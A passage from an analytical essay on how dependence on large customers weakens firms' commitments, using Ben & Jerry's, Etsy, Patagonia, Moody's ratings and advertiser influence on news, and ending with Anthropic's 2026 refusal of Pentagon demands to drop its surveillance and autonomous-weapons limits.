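Documents would be the most useful evidence. The search contracts might let Google cut its payments if Firefox blocks certain ads or cookies, and such a clause would be strong evidence of influence even if Google never used it. Mozilla's internal messages from 2013 could show whether anyone raised the Google contract when the company shelved Mayer's patch. If the engineers argued only about broken websites, the first reading would be much more likely. The dates of privacy launches could also show whether Mozilla tended to delay them until it had signed a new search deal. Mozilla has signed too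 few deals for that pattern to prove much alone, but Opera, another small browser that takes Google's money, would add some cases.

The evidence so far favors the first reading for tracking protection, where no influence from Google is documented and the timing doesn't fit. It favors the second reading for search, where Mozilla has testified that it needs Google's payments to survive. A non-profit owner could leave profits in the company, but it could not get users to like Yahoo's search engine.

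A ban on Google's payments to Mozilla would provide another test. If Mozilla then quickly released features that hurt Google's advertising, that would suggest the contract had been holding them back. If it released none, the result would be less informative, because Mozilla might no longer have the money to build them.

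## Ben and Jerry's, Etsy and Patagonia

Mozilla's owner shares its purpose, but most of its money comes from one customer. Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker, has millions of customers, so no single buyer can threaten it, but since 2000 its owner has been a large company that sometimes dislikes what it does. Its founders relied on a contract to protect its social purpose. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had a certificate, and the clothing company Patagonia now has a trust that holds all the votes.

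### The 2000 merger agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened their first ice cream parlor in 1978 and later used the business to campaign on military spending, farming and gay rights. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever offered $326 million for the company, which had sales of $237 million the year before, according to Just Food.

*The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) rejects the popular story that corporate law forced the directors to sell the company. A detail in the company's *Verified Complaint* (2022) also counts against that story. In 1998 the company had persuaded Vermont to pass a law that let directors consider more than shareholders' wealth, so when the directors sold, they already had much of the freedom that benefit corporations later offered.

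In return, they got an unusual contract, which Cohen (2022) submitted to a court in full in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*. It set up an 11-member board for Ben & Jerry's. Seven independent directors would nominate their own successors, a company called Meadowbrook Lane would nominate two more directors, Unilever would nominate one, and the chief executive would hold the last seat. As sole shareholder, Unilever legally elected every director, but it promised to elect each group's nominees and to remove a director only if most of that director's group asked it to in writing.

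| Matter | Who decides | Who can enforce the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" | The companies that signed |
| Brand, including marketing and trademark licences | The board can block the chief executive | The companies that signed |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of directors | The companies that signed |
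| Yearly business plan | Unilever, if the two sides cannot agree | The companies that signed |
| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever | The companies that signed |
| Removal of a director | Most of that director's group | Also anyone who was on the board just before the breach |

Unilever thus kept the control votes and promised to use them in a certain way. The value of such a promise depends on the means of enforcing it, shown in the last column. After the merger, the agreement's signatories were a Unilever subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's, which that subsidiary owned. The agreement did not specify who could sue Unilever in Ben & Jerry's name.

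For about twenty years this hardly mattered. In 2008 the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, proposed closing the company's first factory. The board objected and Unilever dropped the plan, according to the complaint. The complaint also quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief lawyer on the deal, who said of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." None of these early disputes put Unilever in conflict with governments or a large group of its own investors.

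### Sales in the West Bank

Ben and Jerry's board had received complaints since 2013 about sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and in 2019 its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and several executives went there to investigate. In May 2021 the board decided that selling there was inconsistent with the brand, and in July the company announced that it would stop. Unilever, the owner, said publicly that it had "always recognised" the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. The board prevailed at this stage because Unilever accepted its reading of the clauses on mission and brand.

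Opponents regarded the decision as a boycott of Israel, and many American states restrict the investment of public money in companies that take part in one. Florida and Texas put Unilever on their lists of these companies. Arizona, New Jersey and New York sold, or said they would sell, holdings worth roughly $440 million in total. That was about 0.3% of Unilever's market value, and selling shares takes no money from the company. But the states were putting pressure on Unilever's executives, who answered to shareholders, rather than on the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who did not need any investor's support to keep their seats. Some investors also sued Unilever for not telling them about the boycott at once, but The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reported that a judge dismissed the case.

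Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, also sued, because the decision would end a 34-year business relationship. In April 2022 Unilever argued in that case that a forced licence would "clearly" harm Ben & Jerry's. On June 29 Unilever transferred the Israeli business to Zinger, who could then sell in both Israel and the West Bank.

The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had closed. Each side could cite the contract. The board may block "any action by the CEO" on trademark licences, but Unilever had made this deal itself and was responsible for finance and operations. But another clause forbids Unilever to stop Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations under the agreement.

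No court decided which reading was right. In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, although the parties had stated in their agreement that a breach would cause such harm. The two sides settled that December, and sales in the West Bank continued. Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority. It also agreed to give $5 million to organizations chosen by Mittal and at least $20 million over ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Unilever prevailed because it controlled the business and could complete a sale before a court interpreted the contract.

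### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The next disputes were about what Ben & Jerry's could say. The independent directors claim that Unilever blocked a statement in December 2023 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board, and blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months. They went back to court in November 2024 (Afanasieva, 2024, *Ben & Jerry's sues parent Unilever for muzzling it over Gaza*), and later claimed that Unilever also stopped a post for Inauguration Day in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring the company.

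Unilever had reason to care about these statements because some customers of its dozens of other brands might hold it responsible for what Ben & Jerry's says. The Ben & Jerry's board would bear none of those consequences. But Unilever knew this when it signed the agreement, and it had accepted the company's outspokenness for many years.

Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, was supposed to work with the board on the mission, but Unilever could dismiss him. He had worked at the company for more than thirty years. According to the directors, Unilever's head of ice cream, Peter ter Kulve, told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him. In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

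Even if the directors are right, the agreement promised them only good-faith consultation, so a court could order Unilever to consult properly and Unilever could then make the same choice. The new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, came from Unilever. A board that depends on someone from Unilever to carry out its decisions has much less power than "primary responsibility" suggests.

Greenfield left the company in September 2025 and called the loss of its independence "profoundly disappointing" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025). Cohen now campaigns against the owner. Senf said Cohen "hasn't got a formal role in the company", although the two have breakfast every six to eight weeks (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The agreement had given both founders a say in choosing the chief executive, but only while they sat on the board.

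### Magnum's new rules for directors

On December 6, 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, Magnum, and kept just under 20% of it. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) notes that the plan had already drawn attention to the future of Ben & Jerry's. According to the directors, Magnum had assured investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

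Within ten days Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, counting years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. The limit removed Mittal and two others. By late January 2026 six of the board's eight members had gone and the remaining two had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

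BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reported that the parent calls this a lawful application of governance rules. A nine-year limit is not strange in itself, since Britain's corporate governance code treats a director's independence as doubtful after nine years. The merger agreement also required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. But it set one-year terms with no limit on the number of terms, and it said that Unilever "shall not otherwise remove" directors. The directors argue that disqualifying someone already in office amounts to removing them. The timing, during a lawsuit between the two sides, makes their argument more persuasive.

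Magnum also objects to Mittal personally, and called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) replies that part of the case against her rests on "unspecified comments to unspecified individuals". Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports that Mittal sued Unilever in March 2026. If the accusations are true, her fellow directors had good reason to request her removal, but the agreement left that request to them.

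On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Most of the outcome depended on who could enforce the agreement. Castel held that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He wrote that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), and those powers did not include the right to sue on the company's behalf.

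The directors had warned that this reading would leave their rights dependent on "Unilever's self-policing", and they seem to have been right about that, whether or not Castel read the contract correctly. The board may have primary responsibility for the mission, but if the owner interferes, the only company that could bring a claim belongs to the owner. Castel did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments missing from the 2022 settlement. The right to contest a removal is one of the few the agreement gives to individuals.

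Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that their experience includes civil rights and environmental justice. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Under the agreement, independent directors choose their own successors, but it does not specify who should choose them once none are left.

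The clause protecting the charitable foundation was weaker. The agreement required yearly donations of $1.1 million, adjusted for inflation and sales, and let the board direct them to the foundation. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. But after the first ten years, the donations were required only if the foundation's work remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". The foundation's trustees also had to avoid disparaging the company.

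Unilever audited the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025 and held back most of a payment. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing. It plans to suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. But Ben & Jerry's has signaled that it intends to replace the foundation.

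Customers have not punished Magnum so far. Brady reports that Ben & Jerry's has more than $1 billion in revenue and that its sales grew by 9% over the first nine months of 2026. A boycott by loyal customers might have given the independent directors some of the bargaining power that the contract did not give them.

### Etsy's certificate

Ben & Jerry's and Etsy both became certified B Corps in 2012. B Lab's certification settled none of Ben & Jerry's disputes with Unilever, and it was no more useful to Etsy when investors became impatient.

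Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. Two years later the shares were trading well below that price. In May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock, publicly called for Etsy to cut costs and consider a sale. The same day, Etsy announced that Josh Silverman, a director, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive. It also cut about 80 jobs. A second round of cuts in June brought the total to about a fifth of its staff.

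A fund with 2% of the votes cannot replace a board on its own. Etsy's directors also served staggered three-year terms, so even a majority of shareholders would have needed two annual meetings to replace most of them. The board replaced the chief executive without waiting for a vote. It may have feared one, or agreed with the investors, or both. Etsy's costs had risen quickly, and its share price rose several-fold in the two years after Silverman became chief executive.

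Later that year, Etsy was nearing the deadline to keep its B Lab certificate. B Lab required certified companies to become benefit corporations if their state offered the form, and Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, did. At the time, Delaware required the approval of two-thirds of all shares to convert. If 80% of the shares had been voted, at least 83% of those would have had to be in favor. In November Etsy said it would not convert and would let the certificate lapse. Silverman considered the process complicated and untested for a listed company.

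He was right that conversion was untested. The first listed American company to convert, the software maker Veeva, did so in 2021, after Delaware had lowered the threshold to a simple majority. But Etsy never asked its shareholders, so we can't know whether they would have refused. Investor pressure doesn't fully explain why Etsy didn't convert, since Dickerson had run the listed company for two years without holding a vote.

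Losing the certificate may have reduced sellers' and employees' goodwill toward Etsy somewhat, but investors with votes could still ask whether that goodwill was worth the money.

### Patagonia's trust

Yvon Chouinard, a climber who founded Patagonia in 1973, owned the company with his family until 2022. He considered selling it and giving away the money, but a new owner might not have kept its values. He also rejected a stock market listing, because he expected shareholders to press for short-term profit. In September 2022 the family announced that it had given the company away in two parts:

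| Shares | New holder | What the holder receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the voting shares, 2% of the total | Patagonia Purpose Trust | The power to elect directors and approve changes to the charter |
| All the non-voting shares, 98% of the total | Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that funds environmental work | The profits that Patagonia does not reinvest |

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named people. The 1969 limit on private foundations' business holdings doesn't apply to Holdfast because it is a different kind of non-profit. Holdfast may also spend money on political campaigns.

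At the time, Patagonia was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year. If Patagonia refused a customer and lost a tenth of its profit, Holdfast would have about $10 million less to spend each year, but it could not vote the directors out. Magnum has both the profits and the votes at Ben & Jerry's, while Patagonia's trustees have only the votes. If directors abandon the company's purpose, the trustees can replace them without proving a breach of contract in court.

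Members of the Chouinard family and their close advisers oversee the trust, and they or their successors could still choose directors who care more about growth. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue over this, but American states that allow such trusts generally let the founder name someone to enforce the purpose, so the choice of that person matters too.

Patagonia's best-known fight with a government came before the trust existed. In December 2017 President Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument, a protected area in Utah, by about 85%. Patagonia put the words "The President Stole Your Land" on its website and joined Native American and conservation groups in a lawsuit. They argued that the law allowed presidents to create monuments but not to shrink them. A House committee used its official account to accuse Patagonia of lying. President Biden restored the monument in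 2021, before the court ruled on the argument.

The lawsuit began almost five years before the trust was created, so the trust cannot explain it. Patagonia had been a benefit corporation under California law since 2012, but that status probably made little difference either, because the family held all the votes and wanted to sue. The company also did not depend on the federal government's business, and many of the hikers and climbers who bought its products were likely to approve of the suit.

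Patagonia had also turned away customers while the family owned it. In 2019 it stopped accepting new orders for vests with company logos from many financial firms, preferring businesses with a social or environmental mission. In 2021 it stopped supplying the Jackson Hole ski resort after one of the resort's owners hosted a political fundraiser. Chouinard's convictions explain these decisions at least as well as any legal structure, and they also explain why he created the trust. The trust's value will be easier to judge when leaders who never worked with him face giving up a large account.

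### Benefit status and the votes

Public benefit corporation status gives directors a legal defense when voting shareholders disagree with the company's purpose, but it does not keep the directors in office. If Etsy had been a public benefit corporation in 2017, its directors could have kept Dickerson as CEO and cited their duty to the public benefit, but shareholders who disagreed could still have voted the directors out.

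Shareholders can also abolish a company's public benefit corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has generally needed only a majority of its shares to do so, though its founders can write a higher threshold into the certificate of incorporation. If they set it at 75%, as the Scott Trust's rules do for selling the Guardian, holders of just over a quarter of the votes could block the change. But those holders could not stop a majority from electing directors who interpret the company's public benefit purpose loosely.

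Benefit status would have helped Ben & Jerry's even less. Under rules like Delaware's, only shareholders could have sued. Ben & Jerry's has a single shareholder, which belongs to Magnum, and Magnum would hardly have sued over decisions it had wanted.

The status is more useful when shareholders are divided. A board facing a hedge fund with 2% of the votes can tell undecided investors that it has a legal duty to consider more than the share price. The status can at best delay a determined majority, and staggered terms for directors would lengthen the delay. A company that has just refused a large customer could use a year or two to replace the lost revenue, which might persuade some of those shareholders to accept the refusal.

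## Moody's after its listing, and newspapers that depend on advertisers

To measure how often large customers get their way, researchers need firms that make thousands of similar judgments, some about important customers and some about unimportant ones. Even a long list of single cases like Ben & Jerry's, Etsy and Patagonia can't establish that rate. Credit rating agencies and newspapers both make many such judgments. They don't have safety terms in the strict sense, but they promise the public honest judgments, and their customers often want more favorable ones.

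### Why borrowers pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's has 21 grades, from Aaa down to C, and analysts call each step a notch. The company that issues the bond usually pays the agency. Issuers' fees made up 80% of Moody's revenue in 2007, according to *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013).

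Charging investors instead is hard because a rating is only a few letters long, and one subscriber can pass it on to everybody else. Issuers have better reasons to pay. A higher rating lowers the interest they owe, and financial regulation rewards buyers for holding highly rated bonds. American insurers, for example, had to hold capital equal to 0.4% of the value of bonds rated A or better but 4.6% for bonds rated BB, which on $100 million of bonds comes to $400,000 and $4.6 million.

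Rating agencies usually say that they would not risk their reputation to please a client. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, cite a counterargument by the legal scholar Frank Partnoy. He thinks issuers buy ratings largely because ratings reduce the cost of complying with regulation. If so, an agency could keep selling ratings that investors don't much trust.

### Moody's before and after 2000

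The business-information company Dun & Bradstreet owned Moody's from 1962 until October 2000, when it gave its own shareholders the shares in Moody's, which became a separate listed company. Standard & Poor's (S&P), its closest rival, remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Former Moody's employees later told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that the listing had changed the agency's culture.

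Kedia and colleagues tested this on 8,505 corporate bonds rated by both agencies. The bonds came from 901 companies, which issued them in 1995–1999 or 2001–2005. The researchers counted the notches between each bond's two ratings and compared the average gap in the two periods. A recession or a new accounting rule should affect both agencies and largely cancel out, so a change in the gap suggests that something happened at only one agency.

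| Bonds | Moody's compared with S&P, 1995–1999 | Moody's compared with S&P, 2001–2005 | Shift in issuers' favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.30 notches stricter | 0.29 notches more generous | 0.59 |
| Investment grade (safer) | 0.19 stricter | 0.42 more generous | 0.61 |
| High yield (riskier) | 0.57 stricter | 0.16 stricter | 0.41 |

The overall shift averages 0.59 notches per bond, or 0.85 after the researchers account for differences between the bonds and between their issuers. Almost all of it came from higher ratings at Moody's, since S&P's ratings hardly moved. The researchers estimate that the shift saved the issuer of an average $200 million bond between $260,000 and $380,000 a year in interest.

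Moody's rated some bonds more generously than S&P did, but those bonds didn't default less often, as they should have if Moody's had simply become better at spotting safe companies.

The shift was larger for clients that Moody's had more reason to please:

| Kind of client | Shift for these clients | Shift for the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large bonds from large issuers | 1.01 notches | 0.70 |
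| The 40 biggest issuers of structured products (securities backed by pools of loans) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Companies in industries where Fitch, the third agency, was strong | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Before the listing, Moody's had been about 0.2 notches stricter with large bonds from large issuers than with other bonds, as one would hope from an agency worried about its independence. That extra strictness had disappeared by 2001–2005. The difference in the last row is the largest. Industries where Fitch was strong may have been unusual in other ways, but the result suggests that how easily a customer can find another supplier matters at least as much as the size of its account.

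### How the ratings softened

On average, Moody's was stricter than S&P in every year from 1995 to 1999. In 2001 the gap was close to zero, and in the following years Moody's became steadily more generous to issuers, without announcing that it would.

Richard Michalek, a former Moody's vice president, told the inquiry that "the threat of losing business to a competitor, even if not realized" tilted the balance against independent judgment. Another former employee, Mark Froeba, testified that analysts who cooperated got promotions and bigger bonuses, while those who didn't got poor reviews. He also said banks had learned they could ask for a particularly "flexible" analyst. According to a newspaper report that Kedia and colleagues cite, one manager quadrupled Moody's share of the market for rating home-loan securities by firing or transferring nearly all the group's analysts.

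Raymond McDaniel, then Moody's chief executive, testified that he saw no "particular difference in culture" after the listing. The former employees spoke after a financial crisis that many people blamed on the agencies, so hindsight may have affected their memories. But the bond ratings date from before the crisis, and they changed in the direction the employees described.

If they are right, issuers did not need to demand anything. An analyst who knows that a company can take its next bond to Fitch, and that managers are tracking market share, may give the company the benefit of the doubt a little more often. Each rating would still be defensible, because honest analysts often disagree by a notch.

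### How much of this came from the listing

Before the split, Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, which was already a listed company. Afterwards, Moody's had its own listing and a share price that depended almost entirely on ratings. It judged its executives on its own growth in revenue, operating profit and earnings per share. The chief executive's holding rose from 178,266 shares to 396,303 in two years. The study is therefore better evidence about exposure to the stock market than about listing itself, and it applies only loosely to a private company that lists for the first time.

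S&P is also an imperfect benchmark, because its owner, McGraw-Hill, was a listed company too and wanted revenue from ratings. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that it had ignored its own standards when it rated mortgage bonds. The comparison can show that Moody's became more generous relative to S&P, but not whether either agency was strict enough.

There was also only one listing to study, and anything else that happened to Moody's alone around 2000 could have contributed. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. It is 0.48 notches if we compare only 1999 with 2001, but 0.18 over the period from 1991 to 2009. After allowing for year-to-year changes within each industry, it is 0.47, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The direction is the same every time, so it seems likely that Moody's did soften, but I am much less confident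 about how much.

### Favours for the owners' companies

In their later study, Kedia and colleagues asked whether Moody's also favoured companies that its shareholders had invested in. From 2001 to 2010, its two largest steady shareholders were Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, with 16.4% on average, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9%. The researchers compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 9,550 new bonds. Relative to S&P's ratings, Moody's ratings were 0.47 notches higher for bonds from companies in which Berkshire or Davis had a substantial holding than for other bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these companies' bonds, Moody's was 71 days slower, but it was no faster with upgrades.

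Before its listing, when neither Berkshire nor Davis owned a stake in it, Moody's did not favour the companies they invested in, and the higher ratings it later gave those companies did not predict fewer defaults. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that the two investors simply picked good companies. S&P also seems to have favoured companies in which Goldman Sachs had invested, when Goldman was a large shareholder in McGraw-Hill. The evidence for this is thin, because Goldman met the researchers' definition of a large, stable shareholder for only three quarters.

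Nobody has shown that Buffett asked Moody's for anything, and he testified that he didn't know how it assigned its ratings. Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". Rajgopal, one of the researchers, accepted that the study doesn't prove deliberate favours, but told Emory Business that "there's a lot of statistical smoke".

In April 2009, in the middle of this period, Moody's cut Berkshire Hathaway's own rating from the top grade to Aa2 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). This was an act of independence, and anyone judging Moody's by its public decisions would have counted it as one. But it is weak evidence of how Moody's treated the companies in Berkshire's portfolio on average, which nobody could have seen without comparing thousands of bonds.

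A newer preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimates how the ratings of companies linked to Berkshire would have moved if Moody's had not listed. This method typically uses a weighted mix of other companies whose ratings had moved similarly before the listing. It found a significant and persistent rise in the ratings of the Berkshire companies. This supports the earlier finding with a different method, but the preprint studies the same agency and shareholder, so it doesn't show whether other agencies would behave the same way.

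### Fund recommendations in five publications

HSBC's dealings with the Telegraph involved one advertiser and one newspaper. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) studied mutual funds, which number in the thousands and have costs and past returns that anyone can check. They collected recommendations and other mentions of funds in five American publications from 1997 to 2002 and tested whether a publication was more likely to mention a fund if the fund's parent company had advertised there in the previous year. They controlled for the fund's size, fees and past performance, and for the company's total advertising spending.

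Big advertisers run more funds than other companies, so comparing companies rather than individual funds exaggerates the effect of advertising. Of the companies that spent more than $1 million a year on advertising in *Money* magazine, 84% had at least one fund on the magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 7% of companies that bought no advertising there. A single fund from a big advertiser had a 3% chance of making the list, compared with 1.3% for one from a non-advertiser. The table shows the researchers' adjusted estimates.

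| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Recommendations that advertising changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* | 28% | About 23% |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | About 22% |
| *Money* | 15% | 8 or 9 of each year's 100 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | No effect found |
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | No effect found |

The two newspapers depended much less on fund advertising, which is probably part of the explanation. But the *Journal*'s column reported news about funds and seldom recommended any, so it had fewer chances to favour advertisers. Newspapers may also attract journalists who object more to this sort of bias. Five publications are too few to identify a safe level of dependence between 4% and 15%.

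Ownership explains the pattern less well. Dow Jones published the *Wall Street Journal*, which did not show the effect, and was Hearst's joint-venture partner in *SmartMoney*, a magazine that did. *Kiplinger's*, which depended most on fund advertising, belonged to the Kiplinger family.

The bias may have been unconscious. A former reporter told Reuter and Zitzewitz that writers often ran a database search, then chose among the eligible funds partly by which companies had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters when they visited the magazines' offices. Reuter's earlier study of the magazine *Wine Spectator* found that advertisers' wines got slightly higher scores. About half of the difference came from which wines the magazine chose to taste again, which could happen even if each tasting was fair.

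The favours also cost readers little, because the advertisers' funds went on to perform about as well as the funds they had displaced. The researchers found no clear sign that advertisers escaped criticism. Editors might resist much harder if a favour would visibly hurt their readers.

### Car recalls and government advertising

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and co-authors studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. The papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Car makers want less coverage of a recall and their customers want more, so reader demand can't explain this result, although it could explain why magazines wrote about advertisers' mutual funds.

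This is closer to a safety commitment than fund recommendations are, because a driver who misses the news may keep driving a defective car. The omission is also hard for outsiders to notice, since a newspaper leaves out most of the day's news anyway.

The customer can also be the state. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared the front-page space that Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption from 1998 to 2007 with what the government spent on advertising in each. They allowed for the paper, the month, the scandal and each paper's usual attitude to the president of the day. When government advertising in a paper rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), coverage of corruption fell by 0.23 of a front page a month, or nearly three front pages a year.

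In an earlier version of the study, Di Tella and Franceschelli put one standard deviation of state advertising at 260,000 pesos a month in 2000 prices, when a peso was worth a dollar. That is a small sum for a government. Nieman Lab reported that when a paper's state advertising rose, it also published fewer corruption scoops and followed up fewer of its rivals' scoops. The two larger papers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, reacted less than the smaller ones.

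The study can't establish whether papers went easy on the government to keep its advertising, or the government moved its advertising to papers that were already going easy on it. The second possibility is almost as worrying, because a government that rewards favorable coverage gives every other paper a reason to provide it.

### How a safety term could soften

A safety term can weaken in the same way without anyone changing its wording. Someone at the supplier has to decide what counts as a forbidden use, how quickly to investigate a complaint, and when to make an exception. If the supplier gives a large customer the benefit of the doubt on each of these decisions, the term restricts that customer less and less.

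Suppose a customer demands once a year that the supplier remove the term, and the supplier always refuses. The customer also makes 50 borderline requests under the existing term. A supplier that didn't fear losing the account would approve 20 of them, but this one approves 30. The public knows of one demand and one refusal. The customer has obtained 10 uses that a disinterested reader of the term would have rejected, and nobody could easily pick those 10 out of the 30.

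Most of the cases so far involve public refusals, and therefore understate how much suppliers concede. This applies to well-protected firms too. The Scott Trust or Patagonia's trustees could stop a sale or an open change of policy, but they would probably never hear about it if the firm repeatedly interpreted a clause in a customer's favor.

A term is easier to soften when its wording leaves room for interpretation. Fresenius Kabi's ban on sales to prison departments left little, because a distributor had either shipped to one or not. But people applying a term that requires "meaningful" human control over weapons have to judge what counts as meaningful, much as a Moody's analyst has to judge which of two neighbouring grades to give.

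The studies may exaggerate the danger for safety commitments, because almost every issuer wants a higher rating. The customers who supplied most of Moody's revenue therefore wanted the same thing, even if no single one of them mattered much. Most buyers of an anaesthetic or an AI model don't want its safety term weakened, and some would object. The supplier then faces pressure from one customer, and revenue concentration is a rough measure of how strong that pressure is.

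Anyone can compare Moody's ratings with S&P's or read a newspaper's front page, yet the bias in ratings and news coverage went unmeasured for years. Rivals and researchers can't detect similar bias in a supplier's dealings with a customer, because only the supplier and the customer see how their contract works in practice. If the customer is a military or intelligence agency, few people even inside the supplier may know how it works.

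A supplier could still run a similar study on itself by comparing how it treats similar requests from large and small customers under the same term. Suppose it approved 60% of the large customer's requests and 40% of everyone else's. With 50 requests in each group, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. With ten in each group, the same gap would mean very little, so a supplier with a single large contract might have to rely on outside reviewers who don't know which customer made each request.

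## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two safety terms, set a deadline, and imposed sanctions when the company refused. This pressure was open, whereas an analyst at Moody's could please an issuer without being asked. The most detailed account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), for which Judge Rita Lin reviewed emails, sworn declarations and the government's own files.

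### A contract with two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military users than for ordinary customers. It allowed them to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches the strike on its own. Both limits were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them. Lundbeck, which came to review every order for its sedative, knew far more about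 its customers than Anthropic did about its military users.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its limits and accept a term that allowed any lawful use and also covered contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

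Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. Better models would weaken the argument about weapons but probably strengthen the one about surveillance, a concern that only new laws could resolve.

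On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The order left Michael little room to agree to an exception, but he and Amodei kept exchanging drafts for almost two more months.

### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and other agencies.

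Hegseth also mentioned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. His statement began with the company's work with the military, including its claim to be the first frontier AI company with models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

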